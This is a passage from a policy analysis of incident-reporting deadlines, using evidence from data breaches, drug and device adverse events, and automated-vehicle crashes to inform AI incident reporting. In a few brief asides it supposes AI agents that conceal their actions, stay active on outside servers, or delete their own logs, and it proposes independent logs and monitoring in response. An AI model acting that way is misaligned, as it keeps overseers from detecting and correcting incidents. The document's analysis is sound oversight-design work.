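| Type of breach | Days from breach to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Days from breach to notice | Share removed by a three-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or malware | 158 | 39 | 157 | 23% |
| Insider | 250 | 45 | 258 | 16% |
| Lost or stolen records and devices | 18 | 39 | 50 | 71% |
| Unintended disclosure | 78 | 33 | 112 | 27% |
| All types | 113 | 38 | 133 | 26% |

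The first two columns do not add up to the third because some letters gave only one of the dates. A few very slow cases raise the averages. The median time was 58 days from breach to notice and 32.5 days from discovery to notice.

Even a very short deadline would have removed only about a quarter of the average delay, because most of the delay came before the organisation discovered the breach. A short deadline would have helped much more with lost laptops, which organisations notice quickly, than with dishonest employees, who hide what they do. An AI agent that conceals its actions is more like the dishonest employee, so for such incidents better monitoring would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

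These figures are old, and they describe letters to customers, not reports to a regulator. They also come only from organisations that disclosed a breach and gave the dates. Organisations that left the dates out may have been slower.

Bisogni also found that the state, the industry and the type of breach did not help predict how long an organisation took to send its letter after discovery. Vermont had a 45-day limit, so this is weak evidence that a fixed limit did not speed up the letters. It is weak because about a third of the letters went to residents of more than one of the four states, and a company with customers in both Vermont and California would probably write to all of them at the same time.

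The average American letter went out close to 45 days after discovery, the most common fixed limit. The exact average was 38 or 44 days, depending on how Bisogni treated extreme cases. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) draws a different conclusion from the letters, that companies on average took the longest time the law allowed. But an average near the limit does not mean that companies waited until the last day, because half of the letters went out within 32.5 days and almost a third took more than 45.

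### Notices under the 72-hour rule

The GDPR's 72-hour limit for notifying a regulator has applied since 25 May 2018. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline for this.

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) estimates that regulators in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) received about 162,000 data breach notices in the year to late January 2026. That is 443 a day, up 22 per cent from 363 a day the year before. The total is approximate because some countries publish no figures and many supplied them for only part of the year, which DLA Piper then extrapolated.

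The deadline cannot explain the increase, because it was 72 hours throughout. DLA Piper suggests that more cyberattacks, more media attention and new laws that also require incident reports may have contributed, but says the cause is unclear. A year earlier, the daily average had risen only from 335 to 363. In its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025), DLA Piper thought organisations were probably becoming wary of reporting because a notice can lead to investigations, fines and claims for compensation. DLA Piper did not test either explanation.

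The Netherlands introduced its own 72-hour rule in 2016, and its regulator received 20,881 notices in 2018 and about 27,000 in 2019. Bart Custers, a law professor, argued that the increase showed the rule was failing (Leiden University, *Bart Custers on notification obligation data leaks*, 2020). The rule was supposed to make organisations improve their security, so Custers expected fewer leaks. But the number of notices also rises when organisations get better at finding leaks or more willing to report them.

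Bisogni suspects over-reporting. The Dutch total for 2018 was more than 16 times the 1,244 breaches that one US database recorded for the whole United States that year. Bisogni thinks companies report doubtful cases because European regulators do not publish the notices, so the risk to a company's reputation is small. However, much of the gap must come from differences in what was counted. The US database lists breaches that became public, while under the GDPR a single letter sent to the wrong address can be a breach.

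ITPro's *GDPR fines just 6% of the total cost of data breaches* describes an analysis of 99,460 breaches that organisations reported to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) between April 2019 and December 2022. Organisations took more than 72 hours to report 40 per cent of these breaches, and more than a week to report 18 per cent. Not all of these organisations broke the law, because the ICO's *Glossary of terms* measures reporting time from discovery, whereas the legal deadline runs from awareness, which can come later, after a short check.

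On the Isle of Man, which has its own regulator, 92 per cent of notices arrived within 72 hours in one quarter, up from 82 per cent in the previous one (Manx Radio's *Data breach impact rises sharply as cyber incidents affect thousands*). The island had only 39 breaches in that quarter, so a few late notices would explain the difference.

A common worry about short deadlines is that a company that misses one will keep quiet, because a late report would reveal a second offence. In the UK data, around 40,000 organisations' notices came after 72 hours, so missing the deadline did not stop everyone from reporting, though the data cannot show how many companies it did stop.

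### Breaches that still go unreported

Before the GDPR applied, Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) predicted in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* that many organisations would hide breaches. They argued that a notice can damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so a company will report only if it expects to lose more by staying silent.

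Nieuwesteeg and Faure then estimated the Dutch regulator's chance of catching a company that did not report a breach through random audits. They assumed that one employee could audit 20 organisations a year and that the regulator could spare a quarter of its 72.5 staff. That is enough to audit about 360 of the country's 132,000 organisations, or 0.27 per cent. They treat this as the chance of detection, but they also assume that an audit finds an existing breach only half the time, which would lower the chance to about 0.14 per cent. At 0.14 per cent, a company facing the €10 million fine that the GDPR allows (or 2 per cent of turnover, if higher) has an expected penalty of roughly €14,000. To raise the chance of detection to 10 per cent, the regulator would need 1,320 auditors, at a cost of about €132 million a year.

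Real companies face a higher risk than this because hackers, journalists, customers and former employees can expose a breach. Some also comply simply because it is the law. Nieuwesteeg and Faure mention an economic model in which, without security audits, no fine is large enough to make companies report, but they note that Dutch and American companies reported anyway. They recommend giving companies a reason to come forward, such as a "digital first aid kit" of practical advice from the regulator on containing the breach. Such advice would suit AI incidents well if the authority had seen similar failures at other developers.

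Their paper predicts underreporting without measuring it. Bisogni's data give some idea of its size in the United States. The four states that published letters had about 15 per cent of the country's population but accounted for 57 per cent of the 783 breaches publicly known in 2014. Many of those letters concerned national breaches, so one cannot simply scale the number up to the whole country. Using a statistical model, Bisogni estimated that the public would have learned of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if all states had published the notices, required companies to inform credit agencies, and stopped excusing companies that judged a breach harmless.

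Companies had told only their customers or an attorney general about most of those additional breaches. The estimate leaves out breaches that nobody detected and those that companies concealed completely. It also covers breaches under American law before the GDPR, so it cannot show how much underreporting remains under a 72-hour limit.

Bisogni's results suggest that the choice of which events to report matters a good deal. The number of reported breaches was 21 per cent lower where state law let companies leave a breach unreported if they judged it unlikely to cause harm. Some of the missing reports were presumably of trivial breaches, which the exemption is meant to exclude, but each company judges its own breaches.

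### What changed when US states passed breach laws

More notices are useful only if they reduce harm. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches. Because the laws passed at different times, researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not yet done so. If identity theft rises by 4 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, the law may have prevented an increase of 6 percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

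Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this kind of comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 5.7 per cent.

The effect is less clear over a longer period. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could*, found a similar reduction of about 5 per cent for 2005 to 2010, but no statistically significant effect for 2005 to 2019. The estimate for the longer period is a fall of about 3 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 2.5 per cent. That range includes both no effect and the original 6 per cent reduction, so it is too wide to support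 Vaaler's conclusion that the laws do not work.

Vaaler also found that the laws had no effect on the number of breaches or on how many records they exposed. This result is hard to interpret because a notification law changes which breaches researchers can see. If companies suffered fewer breaches but disclosed a larger share of them, the recorded number could stay the same. Bisogni did find that reported breaches rose after states passed their laws.

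*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of each provision of these laws separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft had followed a similar path beforehand. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by perhaps 3 to 5 per cent, and a duty to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10 per cent. But reports rose by about 5 per cent where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (Maniff and Sullivan, 2016) had also found that some provisions seemed to reduce identity theft and others to increase it.

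Kesari's findings support notifying regulators but not telling the public about everything. One possible reason is that customers who receive many unimportant warnings stop paying attention to the important ones. Another is that people who receive a warning check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the rise would partly reflect better detection. All these studies measure *reported* identity theft, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

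### Separating the deadline from everything else

The results from US states concern whether companies must notify, whom they must tell and which breaches the law covers. They do not show what happens when a legislature changes only the deadline, for example from 45 days to 30 or from 72 hours to 96.

The GDPR does not isolate the effect of a deadline either. In most of the EU, its 72-hour deadline, low threshold for notifying regulators and very large fines all took effect on the same day. Companies had also spent the previous two years reviewing how they handled personal data, and cyberattacks were increasing. If notices then doubled, any of these changes could be the cause. More years of data would not help, because every organisation under the law became subject to the deadline, threshold and fines at the same time.

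Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. A country with a short deadline may also have a stricter regulator and companies that are better at detecting breaches.

A legislature could isolate the effect of the deadline's length by randomly assigning companies to a 72-hour or 96-hour deadline for a year, with the same threshold, fines, form and starting point for the clock in both groups. If that seemed unfair, it could extend the deadline in some countries a year before others and compare the changes.

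Such a trial need not be large by European standards. Suppose 60 per cent of 72-hour notices say how many people the breach affected, and an extra day would raise this to 65 per cent. Researchers would need about 1,470 notices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. European regulators receive that many in a week. A real trial would take longer, because notices from the same company tend to resemble each other, but it would still be practical. An AI authority that received 50 reports a year would need almost 60 years to collect enough for both groups, so people drafting AI reporting rules will have to rely on evidence from fields with more incidents.

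The trial would also have to check which breaches went unreported. With an extra day, a company may discover that a breach was harmless and never report it. The average notice would then look more complete even if no individual notice had improved. The GDPR requires organisations to keep internal records of all personal data breaches, including those they need not report. Auditors could compare a sample of these records with the notices to see which breaches each group had not reported, though a company that hides a breach from its regulator may also leave it out of its records.

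### From 72 to 96 hours

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notices to regulators only for high-risk breaches. This part of its Digital Omnibus is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. The proposal would also create a single EU website for several kinds of incident report and, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a common reporting template.

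The extra day would probably change little. Hickman, a lawyer whose comments White & Case (2026) published, welcomed it but expected "very little difference for most companies", because a first notice has to be general either way, with details to follow. The UK data support this. Of the 40 per cent of notices that took more than 72 hours, almost half took more than a week. At most 22 per cent of all notices arrived between 72 hours and a week, and only some of those would have met a 96-hour limit.

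There is still a case for more time. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues think 72 hours is short for a complicated hack or an insider case, where the organisation has to work out how far the breach went. Bisogni doubts that three days is realistic and suggests different limits for different causes. But Bisogni bases this on the weeks American companies took to write to their customers, and a short notice to a regulator takes less preparation.

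The change in threshold matters much more. At present, a company must notify the regulator unless a breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. Under the proposal, according to a commentary on LexBlog (2025), it would have to notify only if the breach is "likely to result in a high risk". This would raise the level of risk that requires a report. It would also let a company stay silent when it cannot tell how dangerous a breach is, whereas it must now report such a breach.

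Supporters want regulators to concentrate on serious cases. DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated" and finds their wish to receive fewer notices understandable. The Isle of Man classed 36 per cent of its breaches as high-risk in the quarter mentioned above. If the same share applied across Europe, 443 notices a day would fall to about 160, though figures from one small island are a poor guide to the rest of Europe.

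Privacy campaigners have attacked the wider package as a "death by a thousand cuts" for the GDPR. A more specific objection is that the new threshold would make it harder for regulators to correct companies' risk assessments. As Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain, when a company reports a breach but decides that the risk is too low to tell the people affected, the regulator can currently disagree and order it to tell them. If companies had to report only the breaches they themselves considered high-risk, the regulator would rarely hear about the ones they had wrongly judged to be minor.

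Nieuwesteeg and Faure make a related argument for keeping the two thresholds separate. Notifying a regulator costs little and does not tire the public with warnings, so it should have a lower risk threshold than notifying thousands of customers. Kesari's results are consistent with this. On the evidence available, the Commission's longer deadline looks harmless, but its higher threshold could deprive regulators of some of their most useful notices. A simpler form for low-risk breaches, or a monthly list of them, would reduce the workload while still informing regulators.

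The proposal is not yet law. The Council was still working on a compromise text in May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and in August the European Parliament still listed the proposal as awaiting a committee decision, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. In October the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* that it had agreed a negotiating position. If the longer deadline and the higher threshold take effect together, researchers will again be unable to separate their effects. The EU could avoid this by extending the deadline a year before it raises the threshold.

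### Limits of six hours and one hour

Some cybersecurity rules allow far less time than the GDPR. Since 2022, India has required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident to its national response team, CERT-In, within six hours of noticing them. China's rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident. Nieuwesteeg and Faure note that telecommunications companies in the EU must report a personal data breach within 24 hours where feasible.

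A company that has just found an intruder can say within an hour which system is affected, when staff noticed and who to call. It will rarely know how many people's data the intruder took, and may not yet know whether the intruder has left. If a form requires those facts at that stage, the company will leave them blank or guess. The people who must fill in the form are also likely to be trying to stop the attack.

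A deadline of a few hours therefore makes sense only when the recipient has staff on duty who can do something useful with a bare alert, such as warning other operators or blocking an address. An AI agent that is still active on outside servers could be such a case. If the developer has already shut the agent down and nobody else is exposed, an authority gains little from hearing about it on the first night instead of the third day.

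## Why reports arrive late: drugs, medical devices and automated vehicles

Companies often miss reporting deadlines, and the pattern of their delays can help a regulator work out why. The best evidence comes from three mandatory US reporting schemes. Drug makers have 15 days to report, device makers have 30, and makers of automated vehicles have from a few days to several weeks, depending on how bad the crash was.

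### Drug reports and patient deaths

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined more than 1.6 million reports that drug companies sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. US rules give a company 15 calendar days from first receiving the information to report any reaction that is serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label). Other countries use the same limit. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, which compares five regulators, found that only China's differs, in that it also requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours when a drug may have caused a death.

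Companies sent 160,383 of the reports (10 per cent) late. Almost 40,000 took longer than six months. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) gives separate figures for reports in which the patient died. The first row below is what remains after subtracting the late reports.

| Time from company to FDA | Patient died | Patient did not die |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 days | About 88% | About 91% |
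| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | Almost 6% | 4% |

Reports of deaths were therefore about a third more likely than other reports to be late, and about 50% more likely to be over 90 days old when they reached the FDA.

One explanation is that companies hold back reports of the most serious harm. A death is more likely than a rash to lead to a new warning or a lawsuit, so a company gains more by delaying the report. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, three drug makers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. The FDA has also sent companies letters complaining that they changed the date on which they first received a report, or classed a serious reaction as less than serious.

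Late reports can also have innocent explanations. Karaca-Mandic told the student newspaper Minnesota Daily, in *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, that a company's investigation can take longer than 15 days. A death may well take longer to investigate than a rash, since the company may need hospital records or a post-mortem. But the FDA does not ask companies to establish the cause, or even check that a report is accurate, before submitting it. They can send their findings later. An investigation might explain a delay of a few weeks at a cautious company, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of six months.

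The mix of companies could also produce the gap. For example, a maker of cancer drugs might send 20 per cent of its reports late, and a maker of skin creams 5 per cent. If each files 1,000 reports, and deaths account for 500 of the first company's and 100 of the second's, together they send 17.5 per cent of death reports late and 10.4 per cent of the others, although neither company treats deaths differently. According to the Star Tribune, whether particular manufacturers or types of drug account for the real delays was a question for further research.

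Downgrading could also distort the comparison by making injury reports look more punctual than they are. A company can relabel an overdue injury as not serious, which removes it from the 15-day data, but it can't do that with a death.

The study can't distinguish these explanations because it records dates and outcomes but not what each company did in between. A better test would compare reports of deaths with reports of other reactions to the same drug from the same company. Researchers could also check whether late reports were more complete than prompt ones, as they should be if companies spent the extra time investigating. If they were no more complete, investigation was probably not the reason for the delay, but the cause could still be neglect rather than concealment.

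### Medical devices

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) is a later, similar study of medical devices. It covers 4.4 million first reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 13,587 concerned deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions (Physician's Weekly, 2025). Manufacturers had 30 days to report an event after learning of it.

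Manufacturers sent 71 per cent of the reports on time and another 4.5 per cent within 31 to 180 days, according to RAPS. A further 9.1 per cent took more than 180 days, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The remaining 15 per cent or so lacked the accurate dates needed to calculate a delay. The true share of late reports was therefore between about 14 per cent, if all of these were on time, and 29 per cent, if all were late.

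Two-thirds of the reports known to be late took more than six months, so few of them would have been on time if the deadline had been 45 days instead of 30. Something other than a tight deadline caused these delays, perhaps a backlog or a case that nobody was handling.

If a report omits the date on which the company learned of an event, no one can show that the company reported late. A regulator can reject such undated reports, or count them as late until the company supplies the date. California's AI incident form has no field for that date, so every report made on it would be undated.

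Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). They were not necessarily slower than other companies, because they may also have sent half of all reports. To identify slow companies, a regulator needs to know what share of each company's reports were late. Still, a regulator that wanted to halve the number of late reports could have started by talking to these three manufacturers instead of changing the rule for 3,028 companies.

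Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports were infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients, and continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use at home (HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*).

### The standing order on vehicle crashes

The closest long-running precedent for AI incident reporting is an order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. It requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if an *automated driving system* or *Level 2 driver assistance* was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout.

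NHTSA has changed the deadlines twice. FleetOwner describes the original deadlines. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) covers the first change, and Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* compares the second and third versions.

| In force from | Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Air bag deployed or vehicle towed away | Update |
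|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 day | 1 day | Within 10 days |
| May 2023 | 1 day | 5 days | On the tenth day |
| June 2025 | 5 days | 5 days, but a tow-away counts only for automated driving systems | By the 15th of the next month, and only if there is something new |

Minor crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report. Since 2025, a crash generally has to cause more than $1,000 of property damage to be included. Crashes with less damage still count if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so the threshold mainly excludes cases in which another driver bumps into an automated car.

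The evidence threshold is very low. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the reporting deadline starts running when a company receives "notice", which can be a signal from the vehicle, a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint. The company must report alleged facts even if it has not verified them, and give a reason for any information it leaves out. It must send an update if it learns something materially new, but according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it has no duty to look for more details.

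NHTSA said it made the 2025 changes to keep the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, unless it has different information. Companies also no longer have to send updates that contain nothing new, or file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. None of this explains why a company should need five days instead of one to report a death, when it only has to send what it already knows. A longer first deadline could produce fuller reports, but it also delays the agency's response to the worst crashes.

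The number of crashes has not fallen since the change, at least for Tesla, the largest source of driver-assistance reports. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes of Tesla vehicles using driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. This was the highest monthly figure so far. The rules had become narrower by then, so they probably didn't cause the rise. More people may have been using the systems, the systems may have become more dangerous, or Tesla may have become better at finding crashes. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the reports alone, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the miles they travel.

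The data also can't show how the longer deadline affected the quality of reports, because NHTSA changed the thresholds, the form and the rules on duplicates on the same day. The GDPR presents the same difficulty. Outsiders can't even check whether companies meet the five-day limit, because the public files give only the month and year of each date. A March crash in an April report could have been two days old or eight weeks old when it was reported.

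### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Under the older deadlines, most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others one after another. It told the agency that the delays came from a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed.

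NHTSA's questions to Tesla are a useful model for anyone investigating late AI reports. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in October, the agency listed more than 120 suspect reports and asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. For some, Tesla had given its source as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what that meant, what each employee had done to discover the crash and when the first employee heard of it. It also requested a history of system outages since August 2021 and asked Tesla to confirm that it had finished searching its older data for missed crashes.

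These questions matter because the deadline is counted from when the company has notice. If a vehicle's signal reached Tesla's servers in January but a fault kept it out of the crash database until June, the company could argue that it had no notice until June. NHTSA could answer that "notice" covers information in any form, including vehicle reports, so Tesla had notice in January. A prompt report in June would be on time under the first reading and five months late under the second. An AI developer whose monitor records an alert that never reaches a person would be in the same position.

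Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. That day, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing that they would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or a penalty since, so it has not publicly settled whether Tesla broke the rule.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a separate investigation into crashes in which glare or airborne dust obscured the view of the cameras in Tesla's driver-assistance system. One was a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, which Tesla reported 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' view is impaired. The investigation, which NHTSA opened that October and later extended, covers about 2.4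 million vehicles. The update and the investigation might have started months earlier if Tesla had reported the crash within days, though NHTSA does not say when Tesla first learned of it.

### Warning signs in the dates

A regulator can look for five patterns in the dates it receives. Each has more than one possible cause, so finding one is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of misconduct.

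| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunched just before the deadline | The company waits until the last day, or adjusts its discovery dates | Discovery dates against logs and emails |
| A good median with a long tail | The company loses, neglects or holds back a few cases | The case files of the slowest reports |
| Missing dates | Poor records, or an attempt to hide lateness | Whether the company can supply the dates when asked |
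| Batches of old incidents | A data fault, or a belated search of old records | When the fault began, and whether the search is complete |
| Lateness that rises with severity | Concealment, longer investigations, or damage to the evidence | Severe and mild incidents involving the same product |

Reports can bunch up just before a deadline even when none are late. Suppose a company learns of incidents at random times and sends 40 of its 100 reports on days 14 and 15 of a 15-day limit. Those 40 reports are on time, but the pattern suggests that the company could have sent many of them sooner and would do so under a shorter deadline. If it also sends almost nothing on days 16 and 17, a regulator should check the discovery dates, because real investigations sometimes overrun by a day or two, and a company that chooses its own starting date can hide those overruns by choosing a later one.

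Late reports are easier to interpret when they arrive in batches. NHTSA's list includes runs of consecutive report numbers, such as the seven from 9709 to 9715, which are consistent with someone working through a backlog. A single fault probably delayed all seven reports. Late reports that arrive a few at a time throughout the year are more likely to come from a slow everyday process, which repairing one database won't fix.

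The Tesla case suggests another innocent reason why the worst incidents can be reported last. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends crash data to Tesla. The automated reporting process then receives nothing, and the company may not learn of the crash until a lawyer, a journalist or the police contact it. An AI agent that deletes its own logs would have the same effect. In such cases, a penalty for lateness would help less than a second source of information, such as a log that the agent can't access.

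### Why to track the slowest reports

Regulators often publish the median delay or the share of reports that arrive on time. Neither figure measures how late the late reports are. For each of three imaginary developers, the next table ranks 100 reports from fastest to slowest. The reporting limit is 15 days.

| Reports | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
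| Next 28 | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| Next 10 | 18 days | 120 days | 18 days |
| Last 2 | 25 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| **Share on time** | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| **Median** | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Average** | 8.7 days | 21.4 days | 14.2 days |
| **90th percentile** | 18 days | 120 days | 18 days |
| **99th percentile** | 25 days | 150 days | 300 days |

The 90th percentile is the delay of the 90th report in the list, and the 99th percentile is the delay of the 99th. All three developers have the same median delay and the same share of reports on time. The 90th percentile shows that one in ten of developer B's reports has a delay of about four months. Developer C lost track of two incidents for most of a year, which only the 99th percentile shows. C's average delay is within the legal limit.

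The real data have the same shape. Among device reports with usable dates, the median time was under 30 days, but about 11 per cent took more than 180 days, so the 90th percentile was over six months. The drug reports were more like developer C's. Nine in ten were on time, but about 2.5 per cent took longer than six months, so the 99th percentile was also over six months.

Percentiles are useful only when there are a reasonable number of reports. With 20 reports a year, the 99th percentile is the slowest report, and an AI authority would do better to read the file on every late one. It should also wait before judging a recent period. If a regulator checked developer C's record 200 days after the incidents came to light, the two slowest reports would not have arrived yet, and it would see 98 reports, 90 per cent of them on time and none more than three days late. A regulator could correct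 this by grouping reports by the month the incident was discovered and recalculating each month's figures a year later.

### The reports that never arrive

All these figures cover only reports that eventually reached a regulator. Becker's Hospital Review's *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA* quotes Karaca-Mandic as saying that the drug study probably underestimates the problem, because some companies may never report a serious reaction. A company that files 90 reports on time and 10 late has a punctuality rate of 90 per cent, but its rate would be 100 per cent if it never filed the 10 late reports.

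In its October letter, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people and had appeared in the press. In the visibility investigation, the agency concluded that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The order also makes companies with better data look worse. According to NHTSA's page on the order, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, simply because it hears about more of them.

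Finding the missing reports requires data from a source the company doesn't control. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the device study, that calls for active surveillance using data from routine health care. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an outside audit of a random sample of logs, which would also help estimate coverage.

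Until such checks exist, a regulator should be careful in judging a developer that suddenly reports a batch of old incidents. The batch lowers the developer's score for punctuality, but the developer may have repaired a fault and searched its records for incidents it had missed. A developer that had the same fault but never searched its records would score better.

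## Splitting one report into several stages

A regulator can get both speed and reliability by asking for a short notice within a day, when the company may only suspect an incident, and a full account weeks later, when it can support what it writes. Cybersecurity, financial and nuclear regulators already do this.

### Why the first notice can have a low threshold

Splitting a report into stages reduces the harm from a false report. The best evidence threshold is *k*/(*k* + *h*), where *k* is that harm and *h* is the harm from missing a real event, so a lower *k* justifies reporting on weaker evidence.

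The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimates that when a nuclear plant sends a radioactively contaminated person to an outside hospital, a prompt notice takes the plant's staff 4 hours and a detailed written report would take them 80.

Suppose missing a real event does as much damage as losing 4,000 hours of work. If every report takes 80 hours, the company should report once the probability that the event is real passes 80/4,080, or about 2 per cent. If it can begin with a 4-hour notice, the threshold falls to 4/4,004, or 0.1 per cent.

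This holds only if the company can withdraw a notice that proves wrong. If every notice also committed the company to the long report, a false alarm would take 84 hours and the threshold would be slightly higher than before. The calculation also leaves out the authority's time, which matters if thousands of notices arrive.

### Three schemes compared

NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security, covers companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The nuclear column below covers events short of an emergency.

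| Stage | NIS2 | DORA | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of awareness | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of awareness | Phone call within 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of awareness | Within 72 hours of the first notice | Further calls if the plant's condition worsens |
| Final report | One month after the second report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Written report within 60 days of discovery |

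The first notice under NIS2 is an early warning, in which the company need only state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour report adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any technical traces that could help others recognise the attack. The final report covers the likely root cause and the remedies. NIS2 also requires the recipient to reply to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and to offer practical advice if the company asks for it.

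DORA's first notice also contains only limited information. The intermediate report adds details such as the number of clients and transactions affected, and the final report gives the root cause, remedies and costs, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Suppose a bank discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m. It must send the first notice by 7 p.m. If it sends the notice at 7 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 7 p.m. on Thursday and the final report a month after that. If the bank updates its intermediate report after three weeks, the final report is due a month after the update.

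Nuclear plant operators phone an NRC operations centre that has trained staff on duty around the clock and records every call. They have one hour to report a departure from the plant's technical specifications, four hours to report a shutdown that those specifications require, and eight hours to report a seriously degraded safety barrier. The eight-hour limit is for events on which the NRC may need to act within about a day, for instance by sending inspectors.

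The NRC gives plants an optional worksheet that lists its questions in the order it will ask them. It was renewing the worksheets in 2026, and the figures in PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* work out to half an hour per response.

The two stages of nuclear reporting serve different readers. Several plant operators told the NRC that the prompt notices were of little value to them because they contained too little information to act on. They learned from the written reports instead. Some prompt notices, such as the one about a contaminated patient, are never followed by a written report. In 2021 the NRC defended these notices as important, partly because it might need to act on some of them immediately, but its staff have since proposed abolishing them.

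### Withdrawing a notice

On 23 October 2009 the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania told the NRC that three safety relief valves had not opened as set. It reported this 4 hours and 42 minutes after the event, within the eight-hour limit, and later retracted the notice. TMIA, a local campaign group, republished the record, last updated on 11 December, as *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event"*. The group pointed out that the retraction meant the malfunction no longer counted as a reportable event, not that the valves had worked.

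The withdrawal rate (notices withdrawn divided by notices submitted) is therefore an imperfect measure of false alarms. Suppose plants submit 100 notices and withdraw 12. Four of the 12 may describe faults that never happened, five may describe real faults below the severity threshold, and three may be duplicates. The false alarm rate could be 4, 9 or 12 per cent, depending on the definition. A withdrawal form should include a field for the reason.

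The NRC's regulatory analysis states that retraction rates for the kinds of notice it proposes to abolish have all "trended downwards in recent years". Drafters can't tell from a trend how common retractions are, but researchers could calculate the rate because the NRC posts notices on its website, normally by the next working day. A low rate would not prove that the threshold was right, though, since plants that wait until they are certain also have little to retract.

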